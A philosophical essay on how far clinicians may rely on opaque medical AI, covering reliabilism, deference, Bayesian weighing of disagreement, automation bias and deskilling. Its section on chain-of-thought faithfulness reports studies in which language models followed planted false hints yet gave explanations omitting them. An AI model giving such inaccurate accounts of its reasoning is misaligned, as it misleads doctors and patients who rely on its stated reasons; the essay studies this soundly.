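The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors often work without explanations themselves. He gives the example of lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades to stabilise patients' moods although nobody is sure why it works. He thinks doctors' recommendations can be as opaque as a machine's, and that producing good results matters more than being able to explain them.

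Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine doesn't simply accept such gaps. It trains its members, makes them follow agreed procedures, and runs randomised trials to find out what causes what. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works belongs to a profession that is still trying to find out. This is true, but it does little for the patient who needs a decision today, because her doctor's reason for prescribing lithium is that it has worked in trials.

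The lithium example also supports London's argument less than it needs to, because knowing why patients improve can mean knowing that a drug caused the improvement or knowing how it did so. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a clear difference between the groups shows that the drug caused it. Researchers know in this sense that lithium stabilises mood, but they don't know the mechanism. Lithium therefore shows that medicine can do without knowing mechanisms, but not that it can do without knowing causes. A system trained on hospital records may provide neither kind of knowledge.

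Whether accuracy is enough depends on the task. To recognise a disease, a stable correlation is enough, since a rash can reveal an illness without causing it. To choose a treatment, somebody has to know what would happen if the patient received it. Rich Caruana and colleagues report that a neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The correlation was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent away people who badly needed treatment. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the predictions were right as long as hospitals went on treating asthmatic patients the same way.

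Causal theories can be dangerous too. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. So London is right that a convincing explanation is no substitute for testing. But a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows why she chose it for this patient. She can check whether the trials included people of the patient's age, and reconsider if they didn't. If an opaque system recommends the drug, she may not know whether the patient's age affected the recommendation.

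Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque systems more generally, with a view they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can establish that an algorithm is reliable without following its calculations, using evidence such as tests on cases with known answers, checks that trivial changes to the input don't overturn the output, and its past record.

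Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation software doesn't remove an algorithm's opacity. Suppose nobody can follow algorithm A, which classifies skin lesions. Its developer adds a program P, which displays how the size, shape and colour of a mole led to A's output. A doctor who trusts the display needs a reason to think that P describes A correctly, but P is as hard to follow as A.

This is a good argument against trusting such displays without testing them. They can still be useful, because researchers can test P just as they test A. If P attributes the result to the mole's colour, they can alter the colour and see whether A's output changes. The argument also doesn't apply to models simple enough to read directly, such as a points score, which need no P. Even an accurate display has limits. SHAP and LIME, two common techniques, estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction,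 but *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, points out that this doesn't establish a biological mechanism or a cause.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that many of the replies to them questioned whether reliability can replace transparency. The difficulty is that a system is reliable only for certain patients and when used in a certain way. The rare-disease model did far worse with lists of symptoms than with full records, even though the model itself hadn't changed. The claim that machine learning finds correlations tied to their setting is strongest here. A hospital that doesn't know which features a system relies on can't easily foresee which changes will make it fail.

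A system may also be reliable even though the doctor has no good evidence that it is. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* asks what would justify a doctor in believing that a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is trustworthy. A hospital brochure presumably would not justify that belief. If reliability is to replace explanation, the doctor needs to see test results from patients like her own.

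Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable output can justify the belief that a lesion is cancerous, but that a physician still has to deliberate about whether removing it is desirable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling, but caution that in medicine the line between justifying a belief and justifying an action is not always clear. DERM's output in mixed cases is an example, because it gives the more severe label, which is not purely a report of fact.

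Since authority is relative to a goal, each side can be partly right. Kerasidou and Kerasidou have a good case about understanding and about treatment choices that rest on correlations alone, but they have not shown that a machine can't be an authority on what disease a patient has.

### Causes learned from text

Kerasidou and Kerasidou's argument is about machine learning in general. It fits an image classifier such as DERM well, but it is less clear how it applies to LLMs. Training an LLM may consist of finding correlations between words, but many of those words, in trial reports and physiology textbooks, describe causes that other people established by experiment. A model asked why lupus can affect the heart will describe a mechanism. It learned this second-hand, as most doctors did. Few psychiatrists who prescribe lithium, for example, have run a trial of it.

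Kerasidou and Kerasidou also cite the claim that an AI model has no access to a reality outside itself to check its outputs against. That claim applies less well to a system that requests a test for a real patient and revises its diagnosis based on the result.

Still, a model may be able to state a mechanism without using it to reach an answer, as a student can recite a page of physiology and guess at the diagnosis. Bedi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this by taking questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". Somebody who had worked out the diagnosis should notice that it was missing and choose the new option. Every model's accuracy fell substantially. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, take this as evidence that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning.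 That may be too strong, since the change probably makes the questions harder for people as well. But the drop does suggest that exam scores overstate how well those models could reason about an unfamiliar question.

Part of the remaining disagreement is over words. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, describes the philosopher Rico Hauswald's proposal to redefine epistemic authority so that AI systems can qualify. Bell doubts that redefinition helps much with important questions, such as when to rely on a system. He suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were people whose word we might take, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. Calling a system a tool also doesn't determine how people will treat it. Eryol (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making*, warns that vets may gradually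 come to use a system's output as their reference point even if everyone officially regards it as support. This risk is theoretical, and Eryol says it needs testing in practice.

When a person gives reasons for a claim, we want to know whether those are their real reasons. Researchers have started to test this for LLMs.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Many LLMs write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. Either kind can accompany a right or wrong answer, so accuracy scores don't measure faithfulness.

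*Lie to Me* (2026) describes several ways to test whether a model's working reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers can cut the working short, plant a mistake in it or reword it, then see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer despite a serious mistake, the working probably had little effect on it. Researchers can also plant a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation never mentions it, the explanation is incomplete. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on general-knowledge and science questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the working mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

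Afolabi and colleagues ran a hint test with 100 medical licensing-exam questions and three models then available to the public: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added a line to each question saying which option was correct. When the line was false, ChatGPT still chose the option it named in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the false hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

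It is not very surprising that the models chose the hinted option, since the hint came from the user and these models learn to follow instructions. Their failure to mention the hint is more worrying. A patient who writes "I'm sure this is only a migraine" also gives a hint, though a vaguer one. If it affected the answer in the same way, she would read an explanation that cited only her symptoms and take it as independent confirmation of her guess. Afolabi and colleagues tested only explicit hints, so we don't know how often this happens.

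Not everyone accepts hint tests as a measure of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and another arguing that the measured rate of faithfulness depends on which program is used to identify mentions. A short explanation has to leave something out, but a hint that the answer is B is not a minor detail when the model would otherwise have chosen D.

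In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to give up to five reasons for each answer and to quote the part of the question that each reason relied on. They then blacked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls this pattern consistent with models composing their explanations after choosing their answers.

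That reading is doubtful, as the paper checklist for moles shows. A mole that has grown (two points), has an irregular shape (two points) and itches (one point) scores five, and the threshold for referral is three. If any one of these findings is removed, the score is still at least three, so the decision doesn't change. By the blackout test, none of the reasons mattered, even though the score is their sum. Medical evidence is often redundant in this way, and a diagnosis that stays the same without one of its findings may be a good one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

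They also found that blacking out text corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they regard as likely but not definitive evidence of unfaithfulness. This is much weaker evidence than the hint test. The difference is clearest for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT got only eight of the 100 questions wrong to begin with, so its correction rate is based on those eight. For Claude and Gemini, the difference could be due to chance. Blacking out text also slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models.

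The models also passed one test that earlier models had failed. Afolabi and colleagues showed them three worked examples in which the answer was always option B, then a question with a different answer. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. These mixed results support the view in *Lie to Me* that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and form of reasoning.

For simpler models, researchers can replace experiments with proof. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about a patient that guarantees the model's output, whatever the other facts are. The mole above has three such explanations (growth with shape, growth with itching, and shape with itching) because any two of these findings reach the threshold and no single one does.

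Sonna and Grastien apply this to critical symptoms, each of which clinicians treat as enough for a diagnosis on its own. If a patient has such a symptom and the model misses the disease, the model is plainly wrong. If the model makes the right diagnosis, Sonna and Grastien search for an abductive explanation that leaves the symptom out. If they find one, the model would have given the same diagnosis without the symptom, perhaps because of a correlation with no clinical meaning.

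An accuracy test would count that case as a success. But the standard is strict. Even if dermatologists regarded growth as sufficient by itself, the checklist would fail the standard on this mole just because shape and itching also justify a referral. The method also suits models with a list of yes-or-no features, and would be hard to apply to an LLM reading free text.

### How well doctors explain their own decisions

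Medical schools have rubrics for marking how well students and doctors reason. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that these rubrics generally treat the written explanation as part of the reasoning, and says this assumption needs testing for LLMs. It arguably needs testing for people as well.

Psychologists have known for decades that people can be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. An LLM does much the same when it follows a hint but gives a different reason for its answer.

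Doctors can be wrong about how they make decisions. Jonathan Evans and colleagues (1995) asked British GPs to decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to a long series of imaginary patients, then compared the factors the GPs said they used with those that statistically predicted their decisions. The two often differed, and the GPs tended to name more factors than seemed to affect what they did. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals also routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods.

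So it would be unfair to reject a machine because its explanations are sometimes made up after the fact, while accepting a doctor's without question. But the evidence doesn't show that the two are equally unreliable. Afolabi and colleagues did not test their false hints on doctors, and it's hard to believe that three-quarters of doctors would abandon a correct diagnosis because of one unexplained line at the end of a question.

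Doctors also work within the institutions that Kerasidou and Kerasidou describe, which press them to have defensible reasons. Models have a different advantage, because a researcher can give a model the same case hundreds of times with one detail changed, whereas a doctor would remember the case.

### What an opaque system can still provide

Reasons do several jobs in medicine, and a reliable system that can't explain itself does some of them better than others.

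One reason to understand a system is to find its errors. If somebody collects the data, testing can show how often an opaque system is wrong and for which groups of patients, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Opacity also hides errors that the test data share, as in the asthma and pneumonia case. Caruana and colleagues thought a less accurate model they could read and correct was better than the neural network. That model can be better for patients if doctors understand its output and act on it sensibly, because accuracy helps patients only through the decisions people make with it.

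Even unfaithful reasons from an LLM can help a doctor find errors, because a reason can be a good argument without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. If a model attributes a patient's symptoms to lupus and cites an entry in the record, the doctor can check whether the entry exists and whether lupus causes such symptoms without knowing whether the model used the entry. But she can't conclude that the answer is sound because the argument is, since a hint or other irrelevant detail may have produced the answer.

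This kind of checking requires medical knowledge. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated them all favourably and saw little difference between them. The study was small, but it suggests that a written rationale protects a patient less than it protects her doctor.

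Another purpose of giving reasons is to support **consent**. A patient deciding about an operation needs to know what is probably wrong, what the options are, and how likely each is to help or harm her. She doesn't usually need to know how the probabilities were calculated. Patients consent to lithium even though nobody can tell them how it works. An opaque system that gives well-tested probabilities can therefore support consent, as long as a doctor can explain the disease and the treatments. If a classifier flags a mole, for example, the doctor can still explain what melanoma is and what a biopsy involves.

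Opacity does more damage when the output is a recommendation. A system that ranks chemotherapy above palliative care may have put a longer life ahead of a more comfortable one. If neither the doctor nor the patient can see this, the patient can't tell whether the ranking reflects the medical facts or a preference she doesn't share. Bjerring and Busch see a conflict here between the duty to follow more accurate systems and the ideal of patient-centred medicine. Even an accurate forecast may leave a patient with questions her doctor can't answer, such as why her chances are worse than her sister's. Patients whose doctors answer their questions are more likely to keep to a treatment.

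The remaining job is **holding someone to account**, and a reliable opaque system helps least here by itself because it can't justify a decision to a patient harmed by it. People are still responsible for choosing the system, testing it on suitable patients and watching for failures, and good records would let others check whether they met these obligations. But if the system calls a melanoma benign, telling the patient that it is right 95% of the time explains only why the hospital used it, not what went wrong in her case. A doctor who had examined the mole could at least say what she saw and why she wasn't worried, even if her memory of her reasoning is imperfect. Others could then judge whether a competent doctor would have thought the same.

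How much a system should explain therefore depends on whether a clinician reviews its output before it affects the patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical AI that lacks explainability. A clinician who can check an opaque system's suggestion against the patient, the record and published trials can supply most of the reasons the system can't. But if a system sends patients home without a clinician's review, nobody has reasoned about the individual patient.

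## How much weight a clinician should give a machine that disagrees

Suppose a GP believes that a patient's mole is harmless, but an image classifier with a better record than hers labels it melanoma. She can discard her opinion and adopt the label, or she can treat the label as strong evidence and weigh it with what she saw. Philosophers first debated this choice about human authorities, and most of their arguments also apply to machines.

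### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the first option, preemption. On her account, the fact that an authority believes something becomes your reason for believing it, replacing any others you had. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A source is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what it believes than by working out the answer yourself. She allows that even a satellite navigation system can qualify, although she thinks a person's authority is stronger because it involves a relationship of trust.

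The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose the classifier labels 90 moles in 100 correctly and the GP labels 80 correctly. If she always adopts its label, she will get 90 right. She will do worse by sometimes overriding it unless she can pick out its mistakes, because otherwise she will replace more right answers than wrong ones.

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren accepts preemption but rejects this way of justifying it. Raz's original example was about shares, which an investor either sells or keeps, but belief has a third option, suspending judgement. Someone who wants to avoid false beliefs as well as gain true ones may therefore do better to suspend judgement in some cases where she disagrees with the expert. Zagzebski replies that the authority has the same three options, so you should withhold belief when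 the authority advises it. That reply is fair for a good consultant, who will admit to being unsure, but a classifier that has to label every photograph has no output that means "suspend judgement".

Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption also causes trouble when the clinician and the machine agree. If a doctor suspects lupus because of a patient's rash and a reliable system then suggests lupus too, she seems to have two reasons for the diagnosis, but under preemption she should keep only one.

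Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a more careful version, in which laypeople facing expert testimony should set aside their own reasons from within the expert's field but can still use other kinds of reasons. For example, a patient who knows nothing about skin disease can notice that the clinic photographed the wrong mole. The restriction suits patients better than clinicians, because a GP's reasons for doubting the classifier mostly come from within medicine.

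Lange thinks that the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. An authority may not have considered every reason its follower has, and a system's good record tempts people to assume that it has. People can also become attached to a bad authority, and a bad system shows fewer warning signs, such as hesitation, than a bad human adviser. Finally, a follower who gives up her own reasons needs other reasons to replace them, and a bare label doesn't provide any. This last objection fits an image classifier better than an LLM, which will give reasons on request, though they may not reflect how it reached its answer.

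Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which the system's output is one weighty reason among the user's others. In practice, he says, the user should withhold or reconsider deference if:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
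- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. The GP could appeal to the fourth condition if the patient had burned the mole on an iron the week before, since the photograph wouldn't show that. With an LLM that has read the whole record, it is harder to know what the system considered.

Lange's definition and his procedure can give different weight to the GP's own impression of the mole. Her impression always counts for something under the definition, but under the procedure it counts only if she is about as reliable as the classifier or has information it lacks. If she is somewhat less reliable and saw the same mole, none of the four conditions clearly applies, and she adopts the classifier's label, just as Zagzebski would advise.

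### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease. A machine detects 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The clinician's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. For one patient, the machine's result is positive, but the clinician thinks the patient doesn't have the disease.

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of ill patients who produce that evidence divided by the share of healthy patients who do. The odds start at 1 to 9. A positive result from the machine is nine times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones (90% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The clinician judges 20% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones to be free of the disease,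 so her negative judgment divides the odds by four, giving 1 to 4, or 20%. On her opinion alone, the probability would have been about 3%.

The figure of 20% assumes that the clinician's errors are independent of the machine's, meaning that among ill patients, or among healthy ones, she is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. This is often false, since a harmless mole with a ragged edge may fool them both. Suppose that among patients the machine flags, she says no to 18% of those who are ill and 45% of those who are healthy. The ratio of these rates is 0.4, so the odds of illness fall to 2 to 5, a probability of 29%. She could still be right about 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy patients overall, since her false alarms tend to involve the same healthy patients as the machine's.

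| Rule | How often the clinician says no to ill and healthy patients whom the machine flags | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the machine alone | Equally often | 50% |
| Combine the two as independent | 20% of the ill, 80% of the healthy | 20% |
| Combine the two, allowing for shared errors | 18% of the ill, 45% of the healthy | 29% |

A clinician who follows the machine alone assumes that their own opinion adds no information to the machine's result. The track-record argument doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the machine is more reliable than the clinician, and a less reliable opinion can still add information.

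A clinician who combines the machine's opinion with their own can also make fewer mistakes than the machine. Among 10,000 of these patients, always adopting the machine's result would lead to 1,000 mistakes. Diagnosing the disease only when the machine and the clinician both found it would lead to 460 if their errors were independent, and 757 on the shared-error figures. But with independent errors, this second policy would miss 280 ill patients, compared with 100 for following the machine. If the disease is deadly and the treatment mild, the policy with fewer mistakes could easily be worse for patients. It is therefore better for the clinician to estimate the probability of disease than to choose between the two verdicts.

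A defender of preemption can reply that nobody makes these calculations in a consultation. Clinicians seldom know their own error rates, let alone how often they make the same errors as a machine, and in several trials doctors using a model did worse than the model alone. If a clinician weighs the evidence badly, always following the machine may serve her patients better. This objection seems right about unaided judgement, but it is also a reason to work out the weights from data. A hospital could record what clinicians think before they see the machine's output, then check which patients turned out to be ill.

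### Peers and second opinions

*How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* defines two people as epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally competent at assessing it. In its example, two diners who are equally good at arithmetic work out the same bill and reach different totals. Some philosophers think each diner should become much less confident, while others think the one who did the sum correctly may stand by their answer.

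A clinician and a machine are rarely peers in this strict sense. She has examined the patient, while it has processed a photograph or a record, and their error rates differ. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who brought the debate about peers into medicine in 2020, stress that two clinicians who disagree can compare their reasons and may find out who made a mistake, but a clinician can't do this with an opaque machine. She has grounds to doubt her own diagnosis but no good way to assess the machine's, and Grote and Berens argue that this uncertainty may undermine her epistemic authority.

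How well a clinician can check a machine that disagrees with her depends partly on what else she can look at. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) discusses a study in which Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. In one department, radiologists who disagreed with the software about a chest CT scan scrolled through neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. In the other two, they accepted or dismissed the output without examining it. Radiologists working from a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to check the output against.

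Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement," under which a hospital uses the machine for second opinions and asks a second clinician only if the machine and the first clinician disagree. In the example above, if errors are independent, a second clinician who is also right 80% of the time would raise the probability of disease from 20% to 50% by saying yes, or lower it to 6% by saying no. In practice the change would probably be smaller, because clinicians with similar training make similar mistakes. It would also be smaller if the second clinician already knew the first one's opinion.

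The rule saves work, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the machine and the clinician would disagree about 26% of patients if their errors were independent. The rule also misses cases in which they agree and are both wrong. Among 10,000 patients, there would be 200 such cases if their errors were independent and 533 on the shared-error figures, so the rule protects patients least where the machine and the clinician tend to make the same mistakes. A hospital could reduce this problem by also sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second clinician.

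Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest in *Computer Says* treating disagreement as a signal of uncertainty rather than error. The calculation partly supports this. The clinician's opinion alone implied a 3% chance of disease, and the machine's result alone implied 50%. The combined figure of 20% or 29% is too high to dismiss but too low to settle the diagnosis.

### An opinion formed before the machine's

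All of this assumes the clinician has an opinion of her own to combine with the machine's. Hanhart and Zohar point out that she often doesn't. Doctors usually consult a colleague when in doubt, but diagnostic software gives its answer on every case, often before the doctor has looked at it.

Suppose the clinician in the example sees the machine's positive result first, and in half the cases where she would have said no, she says yes instead. If those cases are random, her remaining "no"s are as informative as before, but her "yes"es are much less so. When she formed her opinion independently, a "yes" from both her and the machine meant an 80% chance of disease. Now it means 60%, because many of her "yes"es only repeat the machine's. Anyone who reads the record and treats the two opinions as independent will overestimate the chance of disease. Hanhart and Zohar make a similar point without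 the numbers when they argue that doctors should examine a system's agreement as carefully as its dissent.

Hanhart and Zohar connect this with a distinction between trust and reliance. Following Ferrario and colleagues, they define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while relaxing your checks on whatever makes it reliable. They think a clinician can have good reason to trust the people and institutions behind a system, such as its regulator or the hospital that bought it, without having reason to rely on its output for a particular patient. They say automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily, begins when a clinician stops checking.

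The suggestion that population figures entail nothing about an individual patient is too strong, since a machine's good record on similar patients is some evidence about this one. But that evidence is weaker if this patient is unusual in some way, which the clinician will notice only if she is still assessing the patient herself.

Experiments show that automation bias can be large. In a randomised study that Hanhart and Zohar describe, clinicians who saw the predictions of a deliberately biased model lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone. Some also saw images showing which parts of a scan had influenced the prediction. These images often highlighted clinically irrelevant features, which should have revealed the bias, but seeing them restored none of the lost accuracy. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that a model could be biased in this way. A sound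 model improved clinicians' accuracy in the same study, so the problem was their failure to tell good advice from bad. More encouragingly, dermatologists in another experiment took a decision aid's advice more readily when it was right than when it was wrong.

Asking clinicians to commit to an opinion before they see the machine's may not make them more accurate. In a randomised trial with written cases and a language model, overall accuracy was much the same whether the model gave its assessment before the clinicians or after them, and both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources. The investigators present these results as only suggestive, but they count against the idea that seeing the machine's answer first always harms accuracy, at least with a good model. The trial's main result concerns the final answer, not whether a clinician's agreement still provides independent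 evidence. A hospital that wants to audit its software, or use the clinician as a check on it, therefore has a reason to record her opinion first even if the order makes no difference to average accuracy.

Hanhart and Zohar recommend that order for trainees for another reason. The trainee reads the image and records a conclusion, then sees the software's output, and a supervisor settles any disagreement. Hanhart and Zohar accept that this adds a few minutes and won't work where minutes decide the outcome, or where software screens patients with no specialist present.

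In an emergency, a clinician may have to act on an output she has no time to assess. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) examine such life-critical care in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*. If she can't check a recommendation on the spot, ignoring it means taking a moral risk she can't justify, so she becomes morally obliged to comply. They regard this dependence as harmful and look for a solution in the design of the working environment. The dependence leaves her in much the same position as preemption does, although she never judged that the machine deserved such deference. Some of the checking could be done beforehand, for instance by agreeing which patients the system is unsuitable for.

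### Whether the skill to disagree survives

The weight of a clinician's dissent also depends on her skill. If her sensitivity and specificity in the example fell from 80% to 70%, her independent "no" would leave the probability of disease at 30% instead of 20%. If both fell to 50%, she would do no better than chance, and following the machine alone would be correct. If always deferring to the machine reduced clinicians' skill that far, preemption could become the right policy partly because they had practised it.

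Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles and found repeated warnings that doctors would lose skills they no longer used, including a comparison with pilots who depend too much on autopilot. The articles discuss what might happen, so we can't judge from the number of warnings how likely this loss is.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A 2025 study looked at endoscopists at several centres before and after they began regularly using software that points out possible growths. In procedures performed without the software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

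This was an observational study, so the drop may have had other causes, such as fewer adenomas among the later patients. A more recent prospective trial found no such decline in endoscopists' performance after the software was withdrawn. Hanhart and Zohar, who report both studies, suggest that doctors are less attentive during periods when they regularly work with the software, and that it is unclear how long the effect lasts afterwards. That would make the two results compatible, but neither study measured attention.

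The trial also found that inexperienced endoscopists detected more growths with the software but performed about as they had at the start once it was removed, so they had learned little from using it. Hanhart and Zohar think this fits their worry about "never-skilling", in which a trainee who always has assistance never acquires the skill. The final phase of the trial was fairly small, and it wasn't designed to study how skills develop.

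Lange thinks that the total evidence view protects expertise because it requires clinicians to keep looking for reasons not to defer. This works only if they actually look, and a busy clinician can accept every output while officially weighing each one. Regular practice without the machine seems a more dependable safeguard. How much practice a hospital should provide depends on what it would lose if clinicians' skills declined. If the machine is excellent and reliably available, some loss of skill may be acceptable, as it was when doctors stopped relying on their ears alone to diagnose heart disease. The case for practice is much stronger where the clinician is the only check on the machine.

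### What the patient says

Patients also provide evidence, and clinicians can disregard it because of a system's output. Giorgia Pozzi argued this in 2023 about the automated scores that many American doctors consult before prescribing opioid painkillers. The scores are meant to indicate a patient's risk of misuse or overdose, and are calculated largely from a database of prescriptions. In 2021, Wired had reported on a woman with severe pain from endometriosis. Her hospital stopped giving her opioids, and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient because of a report from such a system. The database had also listed, under her name, drugs that a vet had prescribed for her dogs.

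Pozzi considers cases like this a form of testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving people less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. The score makes the patient look like someone who might lie to get drugs, so a doctor who believes the score has a reason to disbelieve the patient's explanation of why it is wrong.

Discounting a patient's denial because of a high score can be a mistake in reasoning as well as an injustice. The score may reasonably raise a doctor's estimate of the probability that she misuses drugs. Her denial is separate evidence, and its strength depends on how often people who misuse drugs would say the same thing, compared with people who don't. A bare denial may be weak evidence, since both groups would offer it. But if the doctor treats it as even weaker because of the score, the doctor has counted the score twice. An explanation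 such as "those were for my dogs" is much stronger evidence, because few people who were misusing drugs could give it and a phone call to the vet would confirm it. Lange's fourth condition covers this kind of information.

The doctor shouldn't simply accept what the patient says, either. Some patients conceal an addiction that a prescription record may reveal, and an opioid prescription can kill them. But a score built from records can't account for an explanation that nobody has recorded.

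Starke and colleagues propose that when a recommendation depends on a patient's experience or testimony, the system should display a "scope boundary", a notice that this information is missing. The notice could prompt a doctor to ask the patient. Doctors could equally dismiss it, since some of the articles in Schuitmaker and colleagues' review describe doctors becoming numb to alerts. A notice that named the missing fact ("no information on who took these drugs") would probably be harder to ignore than a general reminder to talk to the patient.

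### Deference about what matters

Unlike the factual disagreements discussed so far, a disagreement about whether to operate or stop treatment also involves weighing outcomes against each other. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2019 survey that asked 844 medical students in Munich what should happen if a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagreed about a treatment. Among those who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail and 8.4% that the algorithm's should. In reply to a separate statement, 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose between them. Because the question was about treatment, a student might reasonably doubt that accuracy qualifies an algorithm to decide what is worth doing. Such a strong preference for physicians would be hard to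 defend if the question were who is more likely to be right about a diagnosis. The students had only just started their training, and they answered well before LLMs were in wide use.

Many philosophers think deferring to someone about morality differs from deferring about facts. If a pharmacist tells you that two drugs interact badly, you can sensibly believe her without knowing the chemistry. It seems stranger to conclude that you should stop your father's life support just because a wise friend said so, when you can't see any reason to yourself.

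In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that a friend's word might give you a true moral belief, or even knowledge, but can't easily give you moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is right and to judge similar cases for yourself. Hills thinks we need this understanding to act well, because acting well involves responding to the reasons that make an act right.

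Another explanation concerns track records. We can identify a good weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that we have no comparable independent check on moral judgement. If she is right, we can't apply the main argument for preemption to moral questions. Tests in which panels of doctors mark machines' treatment plans also lack an independent check.

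Zagzebski thinks moral beliefs can rest on authority in the same way as other beliefs. In her view, anyone who trusts her own conscientious judgement has to extend some trust to other people who are equally conscientious, and making an exception for morality is incoherent. She agrees that testimony can't provide moral understanding, but says other people can help us reach it. She also argues that, even if there is no answer key to check a source against, it can be an authority for you if its beliefs are more likely than your own to survive your later conscientious reflection. John Cottingham objects that our moral reflection is itself a product of historical accident, so we should be wary of using it to decide whom to trust. Zagzebski admits the danger, but thinks we can still recognise wisdom in figures such as Socrates and the Buddha, and that we have no better alternative.

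David Enoch defends moral deference on different grounds in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose you may be about to wrong somebody, and you know someone whose moral judgement is more reliable than yours. If you insist on working it out alone, you put your own moral achievement ahead of the person you might harm. The argument is strong when the risk falls on others, as it does when a transplant committee decides who gets a kidney. It is weaker for a patient choosing her own treatment, because she bears most of the consequences herself. It also applies only if you have good reason to think the other judge is more reliable.

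On both Zagzebski's and Enoch's accounts, then, the accuracy of a machine's diagnoses gives a patient little reason to adopt the way it weighs outcomes. She would need separate evidence that it weighs them well. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* likewise says that it makes sense for laypeople to defer on matters where the expert has the relevant expertise.

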